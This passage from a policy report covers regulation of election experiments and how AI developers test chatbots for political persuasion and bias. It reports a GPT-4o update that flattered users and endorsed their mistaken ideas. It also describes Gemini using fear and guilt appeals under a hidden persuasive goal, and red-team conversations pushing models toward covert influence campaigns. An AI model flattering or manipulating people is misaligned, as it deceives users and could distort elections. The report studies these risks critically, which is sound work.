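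Researchers who sent the Montana postcard to European voters could argue that they designed it to measure behaviour rather than influence it. That defence seems weak, because they could measure an effect only if the postcard had one. A survey of volunteers who receive no persuasive message would not be advertising. A university's turnout reminder is harder to classify, because the regulation exempts official information about how to vote, but a university is not an official source.

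If the message is political advertising, it must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and the election. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them online using their personal data, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may not serve most sponsors from outside the European Union. An American university could therefore have trouble hiring a firm to send its messages, even if its own review board had approved them.

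### When an experiment counts as campaign spending

U.S. federal election law has no general exemption for research. It applies to money spent to influence a federal election, so a researcher's purpose matters, as it did when the Federal Election Commission dismissed the complaint about Alabama. An organization that works independently of the candidates must report its spending if it expressly urges people to vote for or against one of them. The law exempts nonpartisan efforts to get people to register or vote, which protects most turnout experiments. States have their own rules, and Montana's commissioner applied a broader test of what counts as campaigning.

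Researchers who cooperate with a campaign risk making an illegal contribution to it. If a university builds a chatbot worth $50,000 and gives it to a candidate for Congress in order to study the conversations, the chatbot could count as a contribution, and corporations, including incorporated universities, may not contribute to federal candidates. Results shared privately with the campaign before election day could also count, because campaigns pay for that kind of information. It would be safer if the campaign paid for its own chatbot and the university paid only for the analysis and published it for everyone.

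Foreign researchers have even less freedom, because US law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. A Swiss team that ran persuasive accounts during a Senate race would risk breaking that law as well as the website's rules.

### Free speech and new rules for AI

The First Amendment limits how closely American lawmakers could copy Europe. The Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets about a school tax in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) and independent political spending by corporations in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), where it also upheld requirements to disclose who paid. A law that made everyone disclose who is behind a political chatbot would therefore have a better chance in court than one that required official permission before the chatbot could talk to voters.

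Courts are examining laws on AI in campaigns. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. Montana restricts some AI-made political messages in the 60 days before voting begins. A former legislator who had used AI images to mock politicians challenged that law in 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the former legislator, reported in a press release, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), that the state's commissioner agreed just before an August hearing that the images were satire. That would end three complaints but would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

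These cases concern people who wanted to make a political point. A researcher who sends a message only to measure its effect has a less sympathetic claim, but courts usually protect the message whatever the sender's motive. Governments have more power to punish false statements about when and where to vote.

A proposal from Canada would rely mainly on campaign finance rules. Hause Lin, who led the experiments with chatbots for Harris and Trump, sets it out in *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The brief explains that Canada regulates an online message as advertising only if somebody pays to place it, or normally would. A party that puts a persuasive chatbot on its own website, or texts people a link to it, may have to count the cost as an election expense but does not have to attach the notice that identifies an advertisement's sponsor.

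Lin proposes that officials treat paid distribution of a chatbot as advertising and that campaigns list its costs separately. Parliament would require partisan chatbots to identify themselves as AI and name their sponsor year-round. Since no public archive can show every private conversation, sponsors would keep the chatbot's instructions and give them to officials on request. This would be useful even to someone who doubts that chatbots change many votes, because the instructions can reveal a plan to mislead that a few sample conversations might not.

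Lin would exempt "genuine academic research". The exemption would spare small studies with volunteers from rules meant for political parties, but officials would need a way to recognize genuine research, since the organizers in Alabama also called their work research. A fair test might require a public design, a named institution and prior ethical review, and might limit the exemption to studies too small to affect the election result.

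### Ways to improve review

The simplest reform would be for review boards to consider the community as well as the subjects. Johnson recommended this after the Montana experiment, and the American Political Science Association's principles already cover effects on elections. A board could require researchers to submit Slough's calculation for each district, along with the largest plausible change in votes. An ordinary board could check that researchers had submitted both, but might not notice that a forecast was out of date.

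Election specialists could help review boards assess election experiments. The Common Rule already allows a board to invite them, but the board has to realize that it needs them. A university that reviews one election study every few years can hardly keep a specialist on its board, so several universities could share a panel of political scientists, election lawyers and former election officials. Members who run election experiments might be too sympathetic to their colleagues, which is a reason to include the former officials.

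Researchers could also notify election authorities before a study starts. Montana's secretary of state would have recognized the state seal on the postcard, and officials who knew about the mailing could have answered the first angry callers. But many American election officials are elected as members of a party, and some will be on the ballot. They might warn their allies or try to stop a study that could embarrass their office. It would be better to notify career staff, who would have a few weeks to point out legal or factual errors but could not forbid the study.

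Public registries would let outsiders check a test's design and add up the effects of several tests in one district. Political scientists already use registries voluntarily, but hardly any of the entries that Slough examined discussed the risk of changing who won. Requiring researchers to answer a question about that risk would fix this. Researchers could keep the details private until the polls close so that voters don't learn about the test in advance. But then the people best placed to object would also hear about it too late. Europe's register of real-world tests has a similar weakness, because only the authorities can see a company's entries unless the company agrees to publish them.

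None of these reforms alone would have stopped the Montana study, because nobody submitted it to a board. Funders and journals would have to enforce them. A foundation could withhold money for a mailing until it had seen a board's decision, and a journal could refuse to publish an election experiment that had not been registered beforehand.

### The case against more review

An election can take place before a review is finished. France held the first round of its 2024 parliamentary election 21 days after the president called it, so a company that applied for approval under Article 60 on the day of the announcement could still have been waiting when people voted. Dartmouth's board took more than three months to process the New Hampshire application, and then exempted it by mistake. A longer form would have slowed the process further, and might not have made anyone read the application more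 carefully.

More review could also discourage useful research. Boards get blamed for studies that cause a scandal but not for studies that never happen, so they have reason to be too cautious. If a board rejects a test of whether a chatbot gives voters the right deadline, nobody will know how many people the test might have helped. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argued in *The New Censorship* (2004) that review boards amount to an unconstitutional system of licensing speech. His argument is stronger for a scholar who only wants to interview people or publish a leaflet than for one who randomly assigns thousands of voters and checks what they did. Still, a board that can forbid a political leaflet has a power Americans would not normally give to a government office.

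Public anger can have the same effect as regulation. In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), Michelle Meyer warned that the attack on Facebook's emotional contagion study could lead companies to keep experimenting but stop publishing. The public knows about that study only because Facebook let its researchers publish it.

Stricter rules for universities would also not cover the largest tests, since campaigns and companies run those themselves. The rules might encourage academics to follow the Cornell model, in which the company runs the experiment and the professor joins afterwards to analyse the results. To prevent this, a university could require its board to review any experiment that its researchers helped to design, whoever ran it, though the company could still run the same test without them.

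## How AI developers should test persuasion and election features

AI companies rarely need approval to change a chatbot already on the market, so voters depend heavily on what the companies choose to measure. Several large developers publish election-related tests, but most of these measure a model's output rather than its effect on users.

### What developers test now

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed its models for persuasion before releasing them. In one test, a model answered archived posts from r/changemyview, and people rated how persuasive its replies were compared with those of the forum's users. Chen and colleagues (2025) criticized OpenAI for basing its o1 model's "medium risk" rating for political persuasion mainly on such judgements. The messages people find persuasive are often not the ones that change minds.

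OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's process for tracking severe risks, which covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that changed who won an election would arguably meet most of these criteria, though its effect would be hard to measure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and rely on its terms of service and monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that including persuasion had been one of the best things about the old framework and that other companies' frameworks lacked it.

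OpenAI has since brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with newer laws in California and Europe. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk levels for manipulation, although it sets three for cyberattacks. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is sensible for a network of fake accounts, which can leave traces across many conversations, but less convincing for a model that gives everyone slightly lopsided answers, because there is no misuse to detect.

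In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets warning thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the company's researchers of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health, then either discussed it with the model or read cards that favoured one side. The model always had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

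In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such tactics when the researchers asked for them, and 8.8% when they did not. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but the researchers detected no difference in effectiveness between the two. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a model's effect on people. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a developer who tests a model in America cannot safely assume it will affect Indian voters the same way.

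These studies measured opinions and willingness to sign a petition or donate money, but not support for candidates. An internal Google DeepMind committee, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the studies. The researchers invented the charities people thought they were donating to, and explained this afterwards in a debriefing with a compulsory quiz.

Anthropic has also studied persuasion by asking people how much they agreed with a claim, such as that colleges should not pay their athletes, showing them an argument written by a person or an AI, and asking again. Chen and colleagues thought this measured real persuasion, but they found the design unclear, partly because the people who read human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants.

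Anthropic's recent election tests use no human participants. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of even-handedness, which uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides. For *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately. According to its system card, the later Claude Opus 5 refused every harmful request in the single-question test but responded appropriately in 91% of 120 longer conversations, in which simulated users gradually pushed it towards things like voice-cloning officials.

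By July 2026, Anthropic listed harmful manipulation among the risks in its regulatory compliance framework. The company's description of the framework at its release had not mentioned this risk. Anthropic's voluntary policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, still had no threshold for persuasion.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) includes Meta's and xAI's risk frameworks alongside their competitors'. Neither company seems to have published a study like Google DeepMind's that measures persuasion in people. Some of the public evidence about their models' political answers comes from Anthropic, a rival. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic has published the test, so either company could check its result.

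### Comparing models without live voters

Researchers can measure a lot about AI persuasion without trying to change anyone's vote. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether to let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Control groups mostly watched an unrelated video.

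In August, talking to a chatbot raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers instead compared the chatbots' effect of 13.6 points with an adjusted figure of 5.9 for the advertisement from their 2025 study. That study had found older chatbots no more persuasive than advertisements.

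In November, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the percentage-point increase in people who took the chatbot's side, compared with the control group. Some chatbots were told only to persuade, and others to persuade with information.

| Model | Told to persuade | Told to use information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
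| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude came first overall, but GPT-5 would have come first if only the simple instruction had been tested. A developer that tests its model with a single set of instructions may therefore badly underestimate how persuasive the model can be. The overall figures are imprecise. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, Claude clearly beat Grok, by 16.7 points to 10.7, but its lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

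The chatbots argued as instructed in all but one conversation, so a developer can't count on its model to refuse such instructions. The study has the usual limits of survey experiments. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, and people's views on two policies may be easier to change than their choice of candidate.

It also shows why developers have to do some of this testing themselves. Outside researchers can usually test a model only after its public release, and newer models can come out while they are still working. That happened between the two experiments. The article appeared in March 2026, and by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

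### What simulated voters can and can't predict

A developer could test on simulated voters instead of people. These are language models instructed to answer as, say, a retired Republican in Ohio. They cost little, and testing on them doesn't change anyone's vote.

Simulated conversations are good at exposing faults. To test Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had experts write 16 scenarios about covert influence campaigns, and another Claude model played the user in ten conversations for each. People would have needed far longer to hold that many conversations. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 would help with a campaign's legitimate messages but declined to plan a posting schedule that would have disguised the campaign's accounts as independent voices.

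Simulated voters are less reliable for forecasting how people will react. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but tended to exaggerate their size. The same year, James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT could imitate Americans' average feelings about political groups, but its simulated people varied too little and its answers changed with the wording of the prompt. A developer could therefore use simulations to guess which of two messages is more persuasive, but not to estimate how many votes either would change.

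Conversations with simulated voters can be unrealistic too. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people behaved differently. Simulated voters also always reply, while most people who get a campaign's text never do. If a developer uses its own model to play the voters, both sides of the conversation may have the same blind spots.

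### When an ordinary update becomes an election test

An AI company can affect an election by updating its product, even if it doesn't consider the update a persuasion study. A new model, rewritten instructions for the model or a different choice of news sources can change the political answers that hundreds of millions of people get. The company may have tested the change only for speed, accuracy and popularity with users.

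OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows how a change in behaviour can pass product tests. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company later said that its offline tests had looked good and that users in a small A/B test had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery.

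People may like a chatbot that agrees with their politics, so a test of popularity could favour a version that hardens their views or repeats their mistakes. On 28 April 2025, the day of Canada's federal election, OpenAI began to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. There is no evidence that the update changed any votes, but a company that measures only user satisfaction would not know if it had.

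### Staged releases, holdouts and freezes

Suppose 400,000 voters in a state use a chatbot to learn about an election, and a new model would move one in a hundred of them from candidate A to candidate B. If the company gives everyone the new model, 4,000 people switch and the gap between the candidates changes by 8,000 votes. The company can reduce this risk in several ways, each with its own drawback.

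In a *staged release*, the company might start with 1% of users, or 4,000 people. Only 40 of them would switch, changing the gap by 80 votes. The company would have a good chance of catching a common error, such as a wrong polling date, before most people saw it. But it would not notice 40 changed votes among 4,000 users, and might release the model to everyone. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra a restricted internal release because of the model's hacking abilities, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A company's employees are a poor sample of voters, so an internal release would reveal little about a model's political effects.

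A *random holdout* keeps some randomly chosen users on the old model after the others have switched. If the company held back 5% of the 400,000 users, it could compare the groups for months and detect slow effects that a short test would miss, but by then the other 380,000 would already have the new model. The company would also have to survey users to learn about their votes, and the 20,000 people in the holdout would still be exposed to any mistakes the new model had corrected.

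In a *freeze*, a company stops changing how its model answers political questions for some weeks before an election. This prevents late surprises but preserves existing errors, and may tempt the company to rush out a new model just before the freeze begins. A total freeze would also block useful changes. Two weeks before the November 2026 midterms, for example, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now offered voting information compiled with state and local officials. It had also begun to turn requested images of election interference into cartoons, so that people would be less likely to mistake them for evidence.

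A narrow freeze seems the best compromise. Shortly before postal voting starts, the company would stop changing how its chatbot describes and compares parties in the place that is voting. It would still correct factual errors and publish a list of those corrections. It would release new models in stages that finish before the freeze, or hold them until after the vote.

### From offline tests to a live study

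Suppose the same company has a new model ready in June and wants to know whether it would shift votes in the state's November election for governor. The state has four million registered voters. The procedure below borrows from earlier work. Lin and colleagues divided volunteers between rival candidates and debriefed them before the vote, Johnson wanted reviewers to consider the whole community, and Slough devised the worst-case calculation. The order of the steps, the sample sizes and the conditions for going further are new suggestions, and no regulator or professional body has endorsed them.

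The company begins offline by asking its old and new models the same 1,000 questions about each of the two main candidates, changing only the names. Reviewers from both parties judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the old model criticizes each candidate in 20% of its answers, while the new one criticizes A in 26% and B in 20%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but A may have done more that deserves criticism, so the reviewers have to check whether the criticism is accurate as well as equal. If the new model's answers are at least as accurate and as fair as the old one's, the company can release it in stages without studying anybody.

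If the answers differ in a way that might matter, the company runs several thousand conversations with simulated voters. It might find that the new model starts to recommend B when a user asks for the fourth time whom to vote for. The company can correct this and repeat both tests. It would need human volunteers only if a difference remained and nobody could tell from reading the answers whether the difference would influence people.

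Those volunteers would first discuss policies that are not on the ballot. The company would recruit 20,000 people, about as many as Chen and colleagues did, and assign half to each model. It would tell them that it is comparing two AI systems and that either might be biased. Asking for their opinions beforehand could remove about three-quarters of the chance variation, and a study of this size should then detect a difference of one percentage point. A large sample is appropriate here because the conversations are not about anyone's vote in November.

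A model may treat policies fairly but not candidates, so other volunteers discuss candidates in elections they can't affect. Some discuss a past race for governor whose candidates have left politics, and others discuss an election in a distant country. The first test may understate the model's effect on opinions because people who remember the race have probably made up their minds, while the second may overstate it because the volunteers know little about the foreign candidates. If neither test finds a meaningful shift, the company should stop testing. If both do, it already has good reason to hold the model back or fix it.

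A live study is justified only if the results are still unclear, for instance if the model shifts opinions about unfamiliar candidates but not familiar ones. The company must also be willing to act on the findings, since it has no reason to involve voters if it would release the model regardless.

For the live study, the company recruits 6,000 adults in the state and randomly gives half of them the new model for five weeks. All participants agree to take part knowing that the study concerns the coming election and that one model might favour a candidate. The company recruits equal numbers of each candidate's supporters to see whether the model affects them differently, but this doesn't cancel out a bias that pushes everyone towards B. Only openly partisan chatbots can be balanced by giving equal numbers of people each side's case.

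Even if all 3,000 people with the new model switched sides, the margin would change by 6,000 votes, or 0.15% of registered voters. The company goes ahead only if a margin that narrow is very unlikely, based on forecasts. Outside reviewers, including someone who knows the state's elections, approve the plan. Before the study starts, the company publicly registers the plan, including the main measure, the sample size and the deadline for publishing the results.

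An independent monitor checks the data every week and would end the study if the new model gave people wrong voting information that the company could not correct at once, if stated votes moved towards one candidate by more than an agreed amount, or if the race became too close. Five checks at the usual 5% significance level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, but stopping a study unnecessarily does voters no harm.

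The study ends before postal ballots go out. The company then tells participants which model they had, corrects any errors and shows them how the other model answered similar questions. The company therefore has to rely on how people say they will vote, but nobody votes before hearing that the model might have been biased.

With 3,000 people in each group, the study could reliably detect a shift of about two percentage points in stated votes. It would probably miss a one-point shift, which across all 400,000 users would change the gap by 8,000 votes. To detect a one-point shift, the company would need about 10,000 people in each group, and the worst case would grow to 20,000 votes. A live study small enough to be safe can therefore show whether the results of the larger volunteer studies roughly hold in a real campaign, but it can't prove that a model is harmless.

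If the study finds a serious bias in a model that is already in use, the company should correct it and tell the public immediately. Otherwise, the company can publish the full results after the polls close, including results that are dull or embarrassing.

### Who should hold the results

A test that measures how much each conversation changes people's opinions also produces the data needed to train a more persuasive model. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that urging people to take a specific action was associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. They warned that this does not prove cause and effect, but a campaign could try the tactic immediately.

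Companies could still build persuasive models if they refused to measure persuasion. OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter users by training it on their approval. A company that rewards a model for long or enjoyable conversations could likewise make it more persuasive by accident, and without a test the company might never find out.

It makes sense to treat findings that help people judge a model differently from those that help someone copy its methods. Developers can publish a study's design, the average effects, the uncertainty and the rate of false statements. They should restrict access to the most effective instructions and to conversations linked to data on how participants' opinions changed. Engineers repairing a biased model need examples of its bad answers, but not a ranking of the replies that changed the most minds.

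The company should not be the only holder of that material, since it could profit from using it. Anthropic shares its general risk reports with its board, independent reviewers, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Persuasion results could go to a similar group, though the company would still control what the group saw. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test Anthropic's models and have the expertise, but a government that faces re-election should not hold data on how to persuade its own voters. A university archive would be safer, if an independent committee decided who could use the data and deleted the conversations after a fixed period.
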